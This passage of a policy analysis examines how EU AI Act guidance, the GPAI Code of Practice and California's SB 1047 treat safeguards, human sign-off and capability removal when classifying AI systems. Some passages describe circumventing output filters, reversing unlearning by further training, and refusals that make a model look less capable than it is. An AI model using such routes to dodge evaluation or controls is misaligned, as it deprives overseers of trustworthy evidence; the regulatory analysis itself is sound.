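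Human involvement can still matter, but only as evidence about the system's task. If an editor finishes a text before the software polishes it, that order helps to show that the software only improves human work. If the software gives an official general references and the official then analyses the case alone, that helps to show that the software's task was preparatory. A person's approval of an evaluation made by the software does not help to show either of these things.

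### Two recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells software that compares CVs with a job description and lists the best candidates. In a nearly identical example from the European Commission, recruiters may review, override or supplement the ranking, but the system is still high-risk because the scores are a primary input to their decisions.

The company now requires a recruiter to approve each invitation before it goes out. If an employer receives 400 applications and the recruiter reads the 20 that the software ranks highest, the recruiter can reject any of those 20 but never sees the other 380. The approval step may save the employer from a pointless interview, but it doesn't help a good candidate ranked 200th.

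The tool also fails all four conditions. Scoring people is more than a narrow procedural task, nobody has assessed the candidates beforehand, the software does not analyse past decisions, and a specific evaluation of a candidate is not preparatory. The tool almost certainly profiles the candidates too, which would rule out the exemption anyway. The company must therefore meet the high-risk requirements. The recruiter's sign-off can count only towards Article 14, and may not satisfy even that if the recruiter has too little time or information to disagree with the scores.

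A more demanding design might require the recruiter to read all 400 applications before seeing the ranking. That would protect candidates much better, but the tool would still be classed as high-risk, just as it would be with a token sign-off. The provider would have a stronger claim to have complied with Article 14.

The company's second tool converts CVs into a common format, sorts degrees into standard categories and puts the results in a database that recruiters can search. It gives no candidate a score. This tool also belongs to the recruitment process, but the Commission would exempt it. (The draft calls the organising of CVs a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. Either condition would be enough.)

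Exempting the second tool does not undermine the reason for the exemption, because the tool does not evaluate anyone and needs no safeguard to keep that true. If the company later added a label for "useful" and "less useful" applications, the tool would no longer be performing a narrow procedural task on the Commission's reading. The company also could not sell the ranking tool as a formatting module and a scoring module and claim the exemption for the first, because the draft assesses such modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals.

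### What remains after the exemption

Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption. They must document their reasons before the system goes on the market and register it in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can ask for the assessment, re-examine the classification and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

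An exempt provider keeps some oversight duties, but these mostly involve recording what the system was like at launch. Such a record would be too little to support exempting a chatbot because of its filter, but a system's task is evidence that stays reliable for longer. Software that only reformats documents will still do only that next year unless somebody changes it.

Condition (c) is harder to reconcile with the Commission's general rule. It exempts software that informs a second look at a completed decision, provided that a person reviews the matter properly, so human review does help a system qualify. Paragraph 71 lists the tasks for which human involvement can serve as evidence, but omits this one. Once a system is exempt, Article 14 no longer applies, and neither do the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

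This exemption partly recreates the problem of letting a safeguard remove the rules that require it. A provider would lose the exemption if it stopped intending the review to happen, but an employer might skip the review while the provider still intended it. The draft limits the resulting harm by requiring that a person has already completed an assessment and that the software only points out discrepancies, without proposing a new assessment.

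### The parallel rule for products

For products, the Commission had to deal with a different safeguard, technical standards. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of the listed safety laws and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. In such an assessment, an independent organisation called a notified body checks whether the product meets the legal requirements. The alternative is internal control, in which the manufacturer does the assessment itself.

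Some safety laws let a manufacturer choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards (European technical standards published in the EU's Official Journal) that cover all the relevant health and safety requirements. Suppose a toy company follows such standards for a toy with an AI safety component. It no longer needs a notified body, so it might argue that its toy does not have to undergo third-party assessment and that, because of good design, the AI system is no longer high-risk.

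The European Commission also rejects this in its chapter on products. It states in paragraph 57 that the option of internal control based on harmonised standards "does not affect the classification of an AI system as high-risk". The manufacturer can choose how to demonstrate compliance, but that choice does not change the product's class. The Commission reasons that the legislature chose to subject these products to enhanced scrutiny before sale, and it treats internal control with mandatory standards as an equivalent form of that scrutiny.

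The weak point is the wording of Article 6(1), as the Commission summarises it, because a manufacturer that may lawfully avoid a notified body is not, in the ordinary sense, required to use one. For toys, the Commission can cite recital 15 of the 2025 Toys Safety Regulation, which states that the manufacturer's choice of procedure "should not affect the classification". The draft applies the same logic to certain machinery but cites no such recital, so a machinery manufacturer would have more room to challenge the rule in court.

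The opposite rule would also be less circular than an exemption for human sign-off. A toy company that stopped applying the standards would lose the option of internal control, need a notified body and return to the high-risk class. But while it stayed outside that class, it would not have to meet the AI Act's own requirements, including human oversight, and a toy safety standard may not cover them.

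Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to harmonised standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover, but it remains high-risk. According to European Parliament Research, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

### Objections from the software industry

BSA, a lobby group for business software companies, wants human review to keep more AI systems out of the high-risk category. In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), its response to the Commission, it argues that a tool does not materially influence a decision if its output needs substantive human interpretation. It would also exempt software that decides whether applicants have the experience a job requires, if a recruiter sets the criteria and reviews the results. For products, it argues that a system is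 not a safety component if a person reviews its output and the system cannot directly control the equipment it analyses.

The last two proposals each combine a claim about the system with a claim about the person reviewing it, and the claim about the system is much stronger. If a recruiter asks for five years' experience and the software only counts years, its task looks much like checking a bar membership number, which the Commission would exempt. Whether software can move a machine is also a fact about its design. Neither point depends on the reviewer, whereas exempting a system because someone reviews it would be circular.

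The Commission has replies to even the stronger claims. It reads the exemption narrowly because the high-risk rules protect fundamental rights, and it stresses that employers have far more power and information than applicants. In one of its examples, a tool that searches for candidates using criteria entered by recruiters, such as years of experience, is high-risk because it produces a shortlist. The draft would be clearer if it explained when a criterion is mechanical enough that applying it is not an evaluation.

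BSA also warns that the rules could discourage safeguards. An AI system that stops a robot when a person comes too close is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The draft can also include cybersecurity tools whose failure would endanger people or property. BSA argues that classifying standard security products as high-risk would burden companies and deter good security practices. Adding a safeguard would then bring new duties, which is the reverse of the circular exemption. The Commission can reasonably answer that people may rely on the robot's stop function and be hurt if it fails. That answer is less convincing for an ordinary password manager, which would need a much more direct connection to physical harm.

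Another dispute concerns general-purpose systems such as chatbots. According to BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk if high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, unless the provider consistently prevents them. BSA objects that no provider can block every such use, so systems would be classified by their capability instead of their intended purpose. It wants contract terms and usage policies to count when a system is classified.

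On BSA's account, one safeguard does affect classification, because a provider can keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class by reliably blocking its use in recruitment. This exemption is not circular, because the high-risk rules require oversight of a recruitment tool, not a block on recruitment, and a provider that lifted the block would bring its chatbot into the class. A contract term forbidding that use is a much weaker basis for exemption, since a customer can ignore it and the provider may never find out. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) interprets the draft to mean that such a term does not keep a product out of the class if its presentation and marketing promote high-risk uses.

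### Whether the draft rules have survived

The Commission had not adopted final guidelines by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. The consultation closed in July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Paragraphs 57, 70 and 71 therefore remain proposals, and the Commission could still soften them in response to industry.

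Even the final text will not bind the courts, although the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow it. Those authorities cannot enforce the high-risk requirements yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. If the Commission dropped paragraph 70 before then, Article 14 would still require human oversight of every high-risk system. A provider relying on a recruiter's sign-off to avoid the high-risk label would have to persuade a court that meeting one of the requirements for high-risk systems exempts a system from that classification.

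## The EU Code of Practice: lighter duties within the same class

The EU can also lighten the duties on a general-purpose model without changing its class. The AI Act describes in broad terms what the provider of a model with systemic risk must do, and a code of practice supplies the detail. One rule in the code excuses a provider from some of this work if a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Safeguards count in that comparison, so they can help excuse the provider from individual duties, though the model keeps its designation. The rule mostly avoids the circular exemption because the provider must still have safeguards, but it reduces the outside testing that would reveal whether they work.

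### What a provider gains by signing

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Under *Article 55*, these providers may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate for this purpose on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

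Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, which would require the regulator to start by assuming that the provider complies. Only harmonised standards give that presumption. The European Commission makes this distinction in its 2025 guidelines, and the Code itself states that it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

Signing the Code still has considerable practical benefits. The Commission will focus on whether a signatory keeps the Code's commitments, and may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain its own measures to the AI Office, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The AI Office also promised that, for the first year, it would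 treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code.

Lighter treatment under the Code does not change a model's class. The Code also creates no obligations of its own, so lighter treatment makes one accepted way of complying with Article 55 easier but does not change the article itself.

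### Residual risk as a test for release

The Code does use residual risk to decide whether a provider may go ahead. For each systemic risk, the provider defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

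The earlier model has a risk of 100 before safeguards and 20 with its filters running. A provider that accepts risks up to 40 may release the model with the filters but not without them. Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin to allow for the chance that users might get around the filters or somebody might deactivate them.

The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report before release. The report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited", meaning after testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. The Office therefore receives something close to both figures, the 100 and the 20.

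A finding of acceptable risk cannot take the model out of the class, because it only permits the provider to proceed. That permission depends on the safeguards. If the provider later wanted to remove the filters, and doing so would materially undermine its case for acceptable risk, it would have to repeat the full assessment before the change reached the market, and the model would fail at a risk of 100.

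### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

To claim the relief, a provider compares its new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. The Code specifies four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A model might qualify for relief on the first of these but not on cyberattacks.

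The reference model must normally have completed the Code's full assessment and been found to have acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published also qualifies at this step, without going through that process. In either case, the provider must have no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

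The provider must also know the reference model well, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that a provider knows its own models this well, but assumes the same for another company's model only if the provider has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. A provider will rarely have all this for a competitor's closed model. Downloading an open-weight model may not be enough either, since the weights alone don't show how the developer trained it.

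The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After identifying the model's risks, the provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
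3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The provider must leave a wide enough safety margin when measurements are uncertain or information about the reference model is missing. It must also justify the comparison in its Model Report.

### A smaller sibling

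Suppose a company has put a model called Large through the full assessment and released it. Six months later it finishes Small, a cheaper model from a separate training run. That run also used more than 10^25 FLOP, so Small is in the strict class. Small has the same tools, filters and refusal training as Large, and scores lower on every relevant benchmark. The company's duties under the Code would change as follows.

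| Duty for Small | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Yes, unless the company cannot find qualified ones | No |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Yes | No |
| Update the Model Report every six months | Only if Small is among the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | No |
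| Publish a summary of the Model Report | If needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | No |
| Identify risks, run internal evaluations and decide whether the risks are acceptable | Yes | Yes |
| Maintain appropriate safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Protect the weights | Yes, with a separate exemption | Yes, with the same exemption |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report before release | Yes | Yes, with reasons for using the rule |
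| Monitor the model and report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

The company must also publish a summary of its general safety framework where this is necessary to deal with systemic risk. It could skip the summary only if all its models were similarly safe or safer. Large, which went through the full process on its own, presumably does not meet that condition.

If the company had trained Small further on computer code, Small might beat Large on a test of hacking skill. Unless the gain was minor and did not materially raise the risk, the company would need outside evaluators for cyberattacks, but still not for biological weapons. It would also lose the exemption from six-monthly updates, because that exemption applies only if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified. Whether it would lose the exemption from publishing a summary is less clear, because the Code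 does not specify whether one failed comparison ends that exemption.

### Whether the circularity returns

The comparison covers both capability and safeguards, but good safeguards cannot make up for capability that is too high. If Small were much better than Large at designing pathogens, its benchmark scores would disqualify it even if the company had excellent filters.

The company also should not be able to lower those scores by training Small to refuse, because the Code requires testers to draw out a model's real abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. It also calls for enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. A company might still argue that a better filter cancels out the added risk from a minor gain in capability. But the exception covers only minor gains, so a better filter could not qualify a much more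 capable model for lighter duties.

In the Code's glossary, "model" normally means all the versions that together create the model's risks, including those with few or no safeguards. When two models are compared, however, the word means a single version of each. The company can therefore compare the filtered versions of Small and Large, but Small fails the comparison if its filters are worse than Large's in a way that could materially raise the risk.

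This makes the relief partly a reward for having safeguards, but the company must still keep them. Suppose it drops Small's filters. Small would no longer meet the third condition, so the company would need outside evaluators again, and it would also have broken its commitment to maintain appropriate safeguards. In the earlier example of a circular exemption, by contrast, the provider could switch off its filters without breaking any rule.

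The loop about evidence partly returns. The third condition covers only differences that the company knows about or could reasonably foresee. The same refusal training might work less well on Small than on Large, and outside evaluators are among those most likely to discover this. The company still has to test its own safeguards, including against deliberate attacks, and watch for signs of trouble after release. This provides much more evidence than there would be for a model outside the class, but more of it comes from the company itself.

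Under the Code, Large would also lose its status as a reference model if researchers found a way past its filters that made its risks unacceptable. The company would then have six months to find another reference model for Small or to carry out all the work it had skipped. This grace period applies only to the skipped work. If the same method worked on Small, the company would have to act on that risk under its ordinary commitments and update Small's Model Report within a reasonable time.

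The outcome is less clear if the company improves Large's filters but not Small's. Small is then less well protected than Large, but no more dangerous than when the two were compared. The reference to a single version suggests that the company may keep comparing Small with the version of Large it originally assessed. The company could then keep the relief even if Small's safeguards fell behind Large's, although they would still have to be appropriate to Small's own risks.

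### When the Code drops a safeguard

A separate exemption in the Code does remove a safeguard commitment, the one on cybersecurity, for a provider whose model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is probably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

This exemption is not circular, because it depends on the model's capability, which securing the weights does not change. It could still be broader than that reasoning supports, since the Code does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a freely available model that is better at most tasks may be less capable at the dangerous ones. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity for every model in the class, so a provider that relied on the exemption carelessly might follow the Code and still break the law.

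### Models inside large platforms

Recital 118 of the AI Act offers a different kind of relief for models that companies build into very large online platforms or search engines that already have systemic risk duties under the Digital Services Act. The corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the models (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 118 AI Act and Digital Services Act when embedding AI models*).

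The recital became more important on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the service must comply with the stricter rules by January 2027. OpenAI could then argue that its work under the Digital Services Act also satisfies some of its duties under Article 55. The presumption covers the model only to the extent that it is part of the designated service, so it should not cover the same model when OpenAI sells it to a hospital or a bank.

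A platform qualifies for this relief by its size, not its safeguards, and a second law still requires it to mitigate risks. The Code's rule compares two models, but the recital relies on an overlap between two laws, so the relief is justified only as far as the two laws cover the same risks. The platform's duty extends to the design and misuse of its service. That would clearly include a recommendation system that spreads election lies, but it is more doubtful that it includes a chatbot's help with a biological weapon.

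The exception for uncovered risks is meant to close that gap, but somebody has to identify such a risk first. Providers usually find one through the evaluations that Article 55 requires. If the presumption also excused those evaluations, a provider might never find the risk that would end the presumption. The recital is easier to defend if it covers only duties that the Digital Services Act duplicates, and the word "corresponding" supports that reading.

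The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of the July 2026 amendments, takes a more careful approach to AI in regulated products. Recital 5 allows the Commission to limit particular duties for high-risk systems where product safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify which products and duties are affected and ensure that protection does not fall. It therefore has to establish the overlap before granting relief, whereas recital 118 presumes overlap until someone identifies a gap.

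### Too broad or too narrow

The exception for older reference models is the easiest part of the Code's rule to criticise as too broad. A statement by the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter, published on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at publication. Their developers could use them as references even if none had completed the Code's full assessment. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models of that age into compliance with the Act. The exception does limited damage because, to qualify, a new model must not score materially higher than its reference. These models therefore cannot serve as references for a more capable successor.

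Much also depends on words the glossary leaves undefined, such as "material", "negligible" and "light-weight". Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the final Code cut back detail on risk assessment frameworks and gave more weight to general principles. In the rule on similar models, that approach lets a company seeking relief be the first to judge whether it qualifies.

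The rule may be too narrow for newcomers. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. Many of those would be well behind the leaders. An established company could compare each new small model with a larger one of its own, but a start-up with no earlier model and no access to a rival's would have to meet the full requirements, even if its model was plainly weaker than others already on sale. The chairs proposed updating the threshold and giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest their classification.

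Meta refused to sign the Code because it feared the Code would harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). That objection concerns the burden of the whole Code, so sparing a company some outside evaluations and reports would address only a small part of it.

Outsiders will struggle to judge from providers' publications how often companies use the rule, or how well they apply it. A provider explains its comparison in a Model Report to the AI Office, but under the rule it doesn't have to publish a summary of that report. The AI Office could publish how many models providers use the rule for, and which systemic risks are involved, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

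## Exempting a model because it lacks the dangerous capability

A provider can argue that its model would be harmless even without safeguards. Because this claim concerns risk before safeguards, an exemption based on it is not self-defeating, unlike one based on output filters. California legislators worked on such an exemption for several months in 2024. The harder cases are models that lack a dangerous capability only because the provider removed it, since the removal is itself a safeguard.

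### California's limited duty exemption

In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). It applied to "covered models", mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strict class. It also offered developers an exemption, called a "positive safety determination". The 16 April version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and made the test for it optional.

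A developer qualified if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters much easier to cause. The bill listed mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and at least that much damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal if a person did it. Other threats of similar severity also counted.

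The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later modifications to the model, including further training, access to new tools or data, and the removal of safeguards against misuse. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate it.

The rule on modifications keeps the exemption from being circular. In the worked example, filters cut a model's risk from 100 to 20. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to assume that somebody might remove the filters, so the lower figure would not have helped the model qualify. A model whose risk stayed at 30 after experts had removed its safeguards and trained it further could have qualified. If its developer then dropped every safeguard, its risk would not exceed what the assessment had already allowed for.

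Safeguards still counted towards compliance. The developer of a model without an exemption had to write a safety and security protocol that gave reasonable assurance either that the model would have no hazardous capability or that the protocol's safeguards would prevent critical harm. A developer could therefore meet this duty with good filters, but the filters did not exempt it from the duty. The European Commission treats filters the same way in paragraph 40 of its guidelines.

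A developer could claim the exemption before training by comparing the planned model with an existing one. The new model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable in general. The existing model had to either be exempt too, or fall below the bill's thresholds and clearly lack hazardous capabilities. A developer that could not make this comparison could train its model under the bill's precautions, test it, and then claim the exemption. In both cases, the developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

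An exempt developer no longer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow a safety protocol, add safeguards before release or certify compliance every year. It still had to report some incidents. Under the April wording, these included unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, but not theft of the model's weights.

An exemption gave no protection if the developer had claimed it unreasonably, for instance by ignoring a foreseeable weakness in its tests. But a weakness counted as foreseeable only if another developer or a recognised body had identified it by the time the model was released. If researchers found a better way to draw out the model's abilities a year after release, the exemption would still have been reasonable. The safety margin had to cover such discoveries, so the loop about evidence partly remained.

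### Why California dropped it

The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a "catch-22" (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). It argued that a developer had to establish that its model was harmless before training it, but could find this out only by training it. This was a fair complaint about exemptions claimed before training, which would have been useless to a company building the most capable model yet. But the Chamber was wrong to conclude that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models at all, because a company could train a model without an exemption if it took the required precautions.

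The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, universities and developers that promotes open-source AI, raised a better objection in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It predicted that few models, if any, would qualify for the exemption, because fine-tuning and other modifications "could introduce almost anything to the model". Taken literally, the bill did have this problem. Almost any large model could become dangerous with enough further training on the right material, so a test that allows unlimited training provides very little information about the model the developer built.

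*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed counting a modification only if it used less than 25% of the model's original training compute and cost, and perhaps only if people could do it with methods invented within the next two years. For a model at the bill's threshold, 25% is 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for putting a whole model in its strict class. Few criminals could afford that. The post would also have accepted a limit of 2%, which seems closer to what an attacker might manage, though still expensive.

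The Assembly committee considered the bill on 18 June 2024 and proposed removing the exemption. The committee found it confusing that developers had to assess a model that did not yet exist. It also argued that the bill treated advanced models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models".

The second reason is hard to reconcile with the committee's analysis, which accepts that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". Compute is only a proxy for danger, and an exemption is one way to correct its errors. The committee preferred to let a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the compute threshold from 2027. A higher threshold could have freed a whole generation of harmless models from the rules, but the regulator couldn't have used it to exempt a single harmless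 model that took unusually large amounts of compute to train, such as a very large weather model.

*Thoughts on SB 1047* defended the exemption because its author expected the first models above the threshold to lack hazardous capabilities, so the exemption would have applied to many ordinary cases. Perhaps three organisations would have had to prove from scratch that their models were harmless, and developers of weaker models could then have relied on comparisons with those models. The author thought removing the exemption probably made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety.

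That is mostly right about safeguards, since a harmless model does not need many, but it overlooks the oversight duties. Under the committee's version, every developer of a covered model had to assess the model's risks, report incidents within 72 hours, certify compliance each year and, from 2028, undergo an outside audit. These duties might reveal that a developer had wrongly concluded that its model was harmless. The legislature could have largely addressed both concerns by exempting harmless models from the safeguard duties but keeping lighter oversight duties for them.

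Comparisons between models created two further problems. *Thoughts on SB 1047* raises one of them without resolving it: if a court overturned the first developer's exemption, it is unclear what would happen to a second developer that had relied on it. (The EU's Code of Practice deals with the same situation through its six-month grace period.)

The other problem was that the definitions were circular. The version that reached the committee in June defined a hazardous capability by comparison with what people could do without access to a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so the baseline included help from exempt models. If one exempt model made an attack slightly easier, the next would count as hazardous only if it made the attack significantly easier still. A series of models could each have qualified for the exemption by adding only a little help beyond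 the one before. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools available in 2024, would have prevented this.

The legislature removed the exemption. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next version of the bill to 20 June, two days after the hearing. The governor vetoed the final bill in September, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. The veto was not a judgment on the exemption, because the legislature had removed it months earlier.

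California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, has no comparable exemption. As enacted, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer cannot avoid the law by adding safeguards such as a filter or by showing that its model is harmless, because neither changes the amount of training or revenue.

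### When removing the capability is the safeguard

A company that wants its model to be useless to someone planning a biological attack could filter its answers, which would leave the knowledge in the model, or try to make sure that the model does not have the knowledge.

A company can keep a model from having a dangerous capability by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, so the model never learns from it. Another way is unlearning, in which the company trains the model normally and then adjusts its weights to make it perform badly on the dangerous subject, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Both methods act on what the model can do, but one takes more work to reverse than the other.

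| Safeguard | What it changes | How somebody could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The service around the model | Switch it off, or run the weights without it |
| Refusal training | How the model responds to dangerous requests | Train the model further |
| Unlearning | Knowledge the model has already acquired | Train the model further, which may revive knowledge that was only suppressed |
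| Training-data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | Teach it the missing material |

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. These models need such safeguards most because once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer make them use an output filter, so any protection has to be in the weights themselves.

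Resistance to tampering is a matter of degree, because someone with enough time, computing power and suitable text could still teach the model what it lacks. An exemption should depend on whether the people the law is meant to stop have those resources.

SB 1047 handled this sensibly. It required the developer to consider what the model could do after experts modified it, and did not list techniques that counted as removing a capability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that unlearning and data filtering each reduce a model's risk from 100 to 15, and experts then spend the same modest amount on retraining each model. If the unlearned model returns to 70 and the filtered one rises only to 30, only the filtered model stays under the limit of 40. An unlearning method that held up as well as filtering would have been treated the same way.

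An exemption for a model that passed this test would mostly avoid circularity, because the effect of the filtering would outlast the duty to filter. Reversing that effect would cost the company money and take a deliberate decision, so a duty to notify the regulator of changes works better here than for an output filter.

The company might not filter the data for its next model. But that model would need its own exemption, and without the filtering it would presumably fail the test.

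Access to tools and data is a more serious difficulty, because a model that was never trained on a scientific paper may still be able to use it if a user pastes it in or a search engine finds it. The better the model is at reading and reasoning, the less protection the gap in its training provides. SB 1047 dealt with this by counting access to tools and data as a modification. A developer could not have relied on the gap without considering what its model could do if given the missing documents. Many filtered models, particularly the most capable ones, would probably have failed to qualify for an exemption for this reason.

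The regulator would also need to test the finished model, because a record of what the company deleted doesn't show whether its search missed some documents or whether the model can infer some of the missing facts from ordinary chemistry and biology. Data filtering is therefore a weak basis for an exemption granted before training, when nobody can test the model.

### How the EU rule applies to a filtered model

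In the EU, a provider can offer data filtering as evidence about a model's capabilities under paragraph 35 of the European Commission's guidelines. That paragraph also covers the model's tools and how much text it can take in at once, so the Commission could consider whether the model might look up what it had not learned.

However, this evidence will rarely get a leading model out of the strict class. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and removes hazardous biology from the data. The model matches the world's best at programming, mathematics and general reasoning, but has little knowledge of pathogens. It is still among the most advanced models, so it stays in the strict class, and under paragraph 40 the filtering counts only towards compliance.

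A provider might reply that its model does not match the most advanced models in every capability, since the definition could be read to cover only models that do. This reading would exempt almost every provider, because even a leading model is usually worse than some rival at something.

The Commission's result is right for this model, which could still help with a cyberattack or manipulate people. The result would have been the same under SB 1047, whose hazardous capabilities included cyberattacks and criminal conduct by the model itself. To be exempt, a company that had filtered out only biology would also have had to rule out the other dangers.

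California's exemption would have covered a model that was highly capable in general but had none of the listed dangerous capabilities, whereas the EU would normally keep it in the class. Such a model may be hard to build, because the skills that help a programmer find and repair a security flaw also help an attacker exploit it. A company that wanted to leave the EU's class by filtering would have to remove so much that its model fell behind its rivals overall, and few companies would choose to do that. The Code of Practice offers a more realistic reward, because filtering out biology could help the company earn lighter duties for that risk alone.

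### ESM3: a narrow model that may be dangerous

A biological model, such as a protein model, may be useless for most of what a chatbot does but useful to someone designing a pathogen. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU should regulate one such family of models, though they conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully do so now.

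ESM3 predicts missing information about a protein's sequence, structure and function from the part a user supplies, which allows researchers to design proteins that do not exist in nature. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the other two only through its own service, which filters requests for safety. The AI Act does not appear to require those filters, so whether to keep them is the company's choice.

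Only a general-purpose model can be in the strict class. The Commission's usual test is whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins. The Commission's examples of models that fall outside the definition include one trained only to model physical systems, which seems fairly close to ESM3.

Qureshi and colleagues believe that even the smallest version meets the compute part of this test, and give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure is inconsistent with other numbers in their paper. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or small unit of data, in the training set. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, which gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one-fifteenth of the Commission's threshold.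 The same calculation for the version with 98 billion parameters gives about 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure may belong to that model. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, fails both parts of the test.

This makes their case harder but not impossible, because the test is only indicative. The Commission accepts that a model below the compute figure can, in exceptional cases, count as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Qureshi and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify whether a range of tasks within one field is enough. They also cite Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. Annex XIII, which guides the Commission when it designates models individually, mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. This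 suggests that a biological model could qualify, although the reference may only be meant to cover chatbots that also handle protein sequences.

Whether ESM3 is dangerous is also disputed. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than experiments, and that their framework combines practical obstacles, such as getting materials and laboratory access, into a single step. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The paper gives a regulator good reason to test ESM3, but it does not establish that the model is dangerous.

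SB 1047 would not have covered ESM3 either. The bill's test for hazardous capabilities applied only to models that were already covered, and ESM3 was trained with far fewer than the 10^26 operations required for coverage. The test could only exempt harmless models above the compute threshold, so a dangerous model below it would have remained uncovered.

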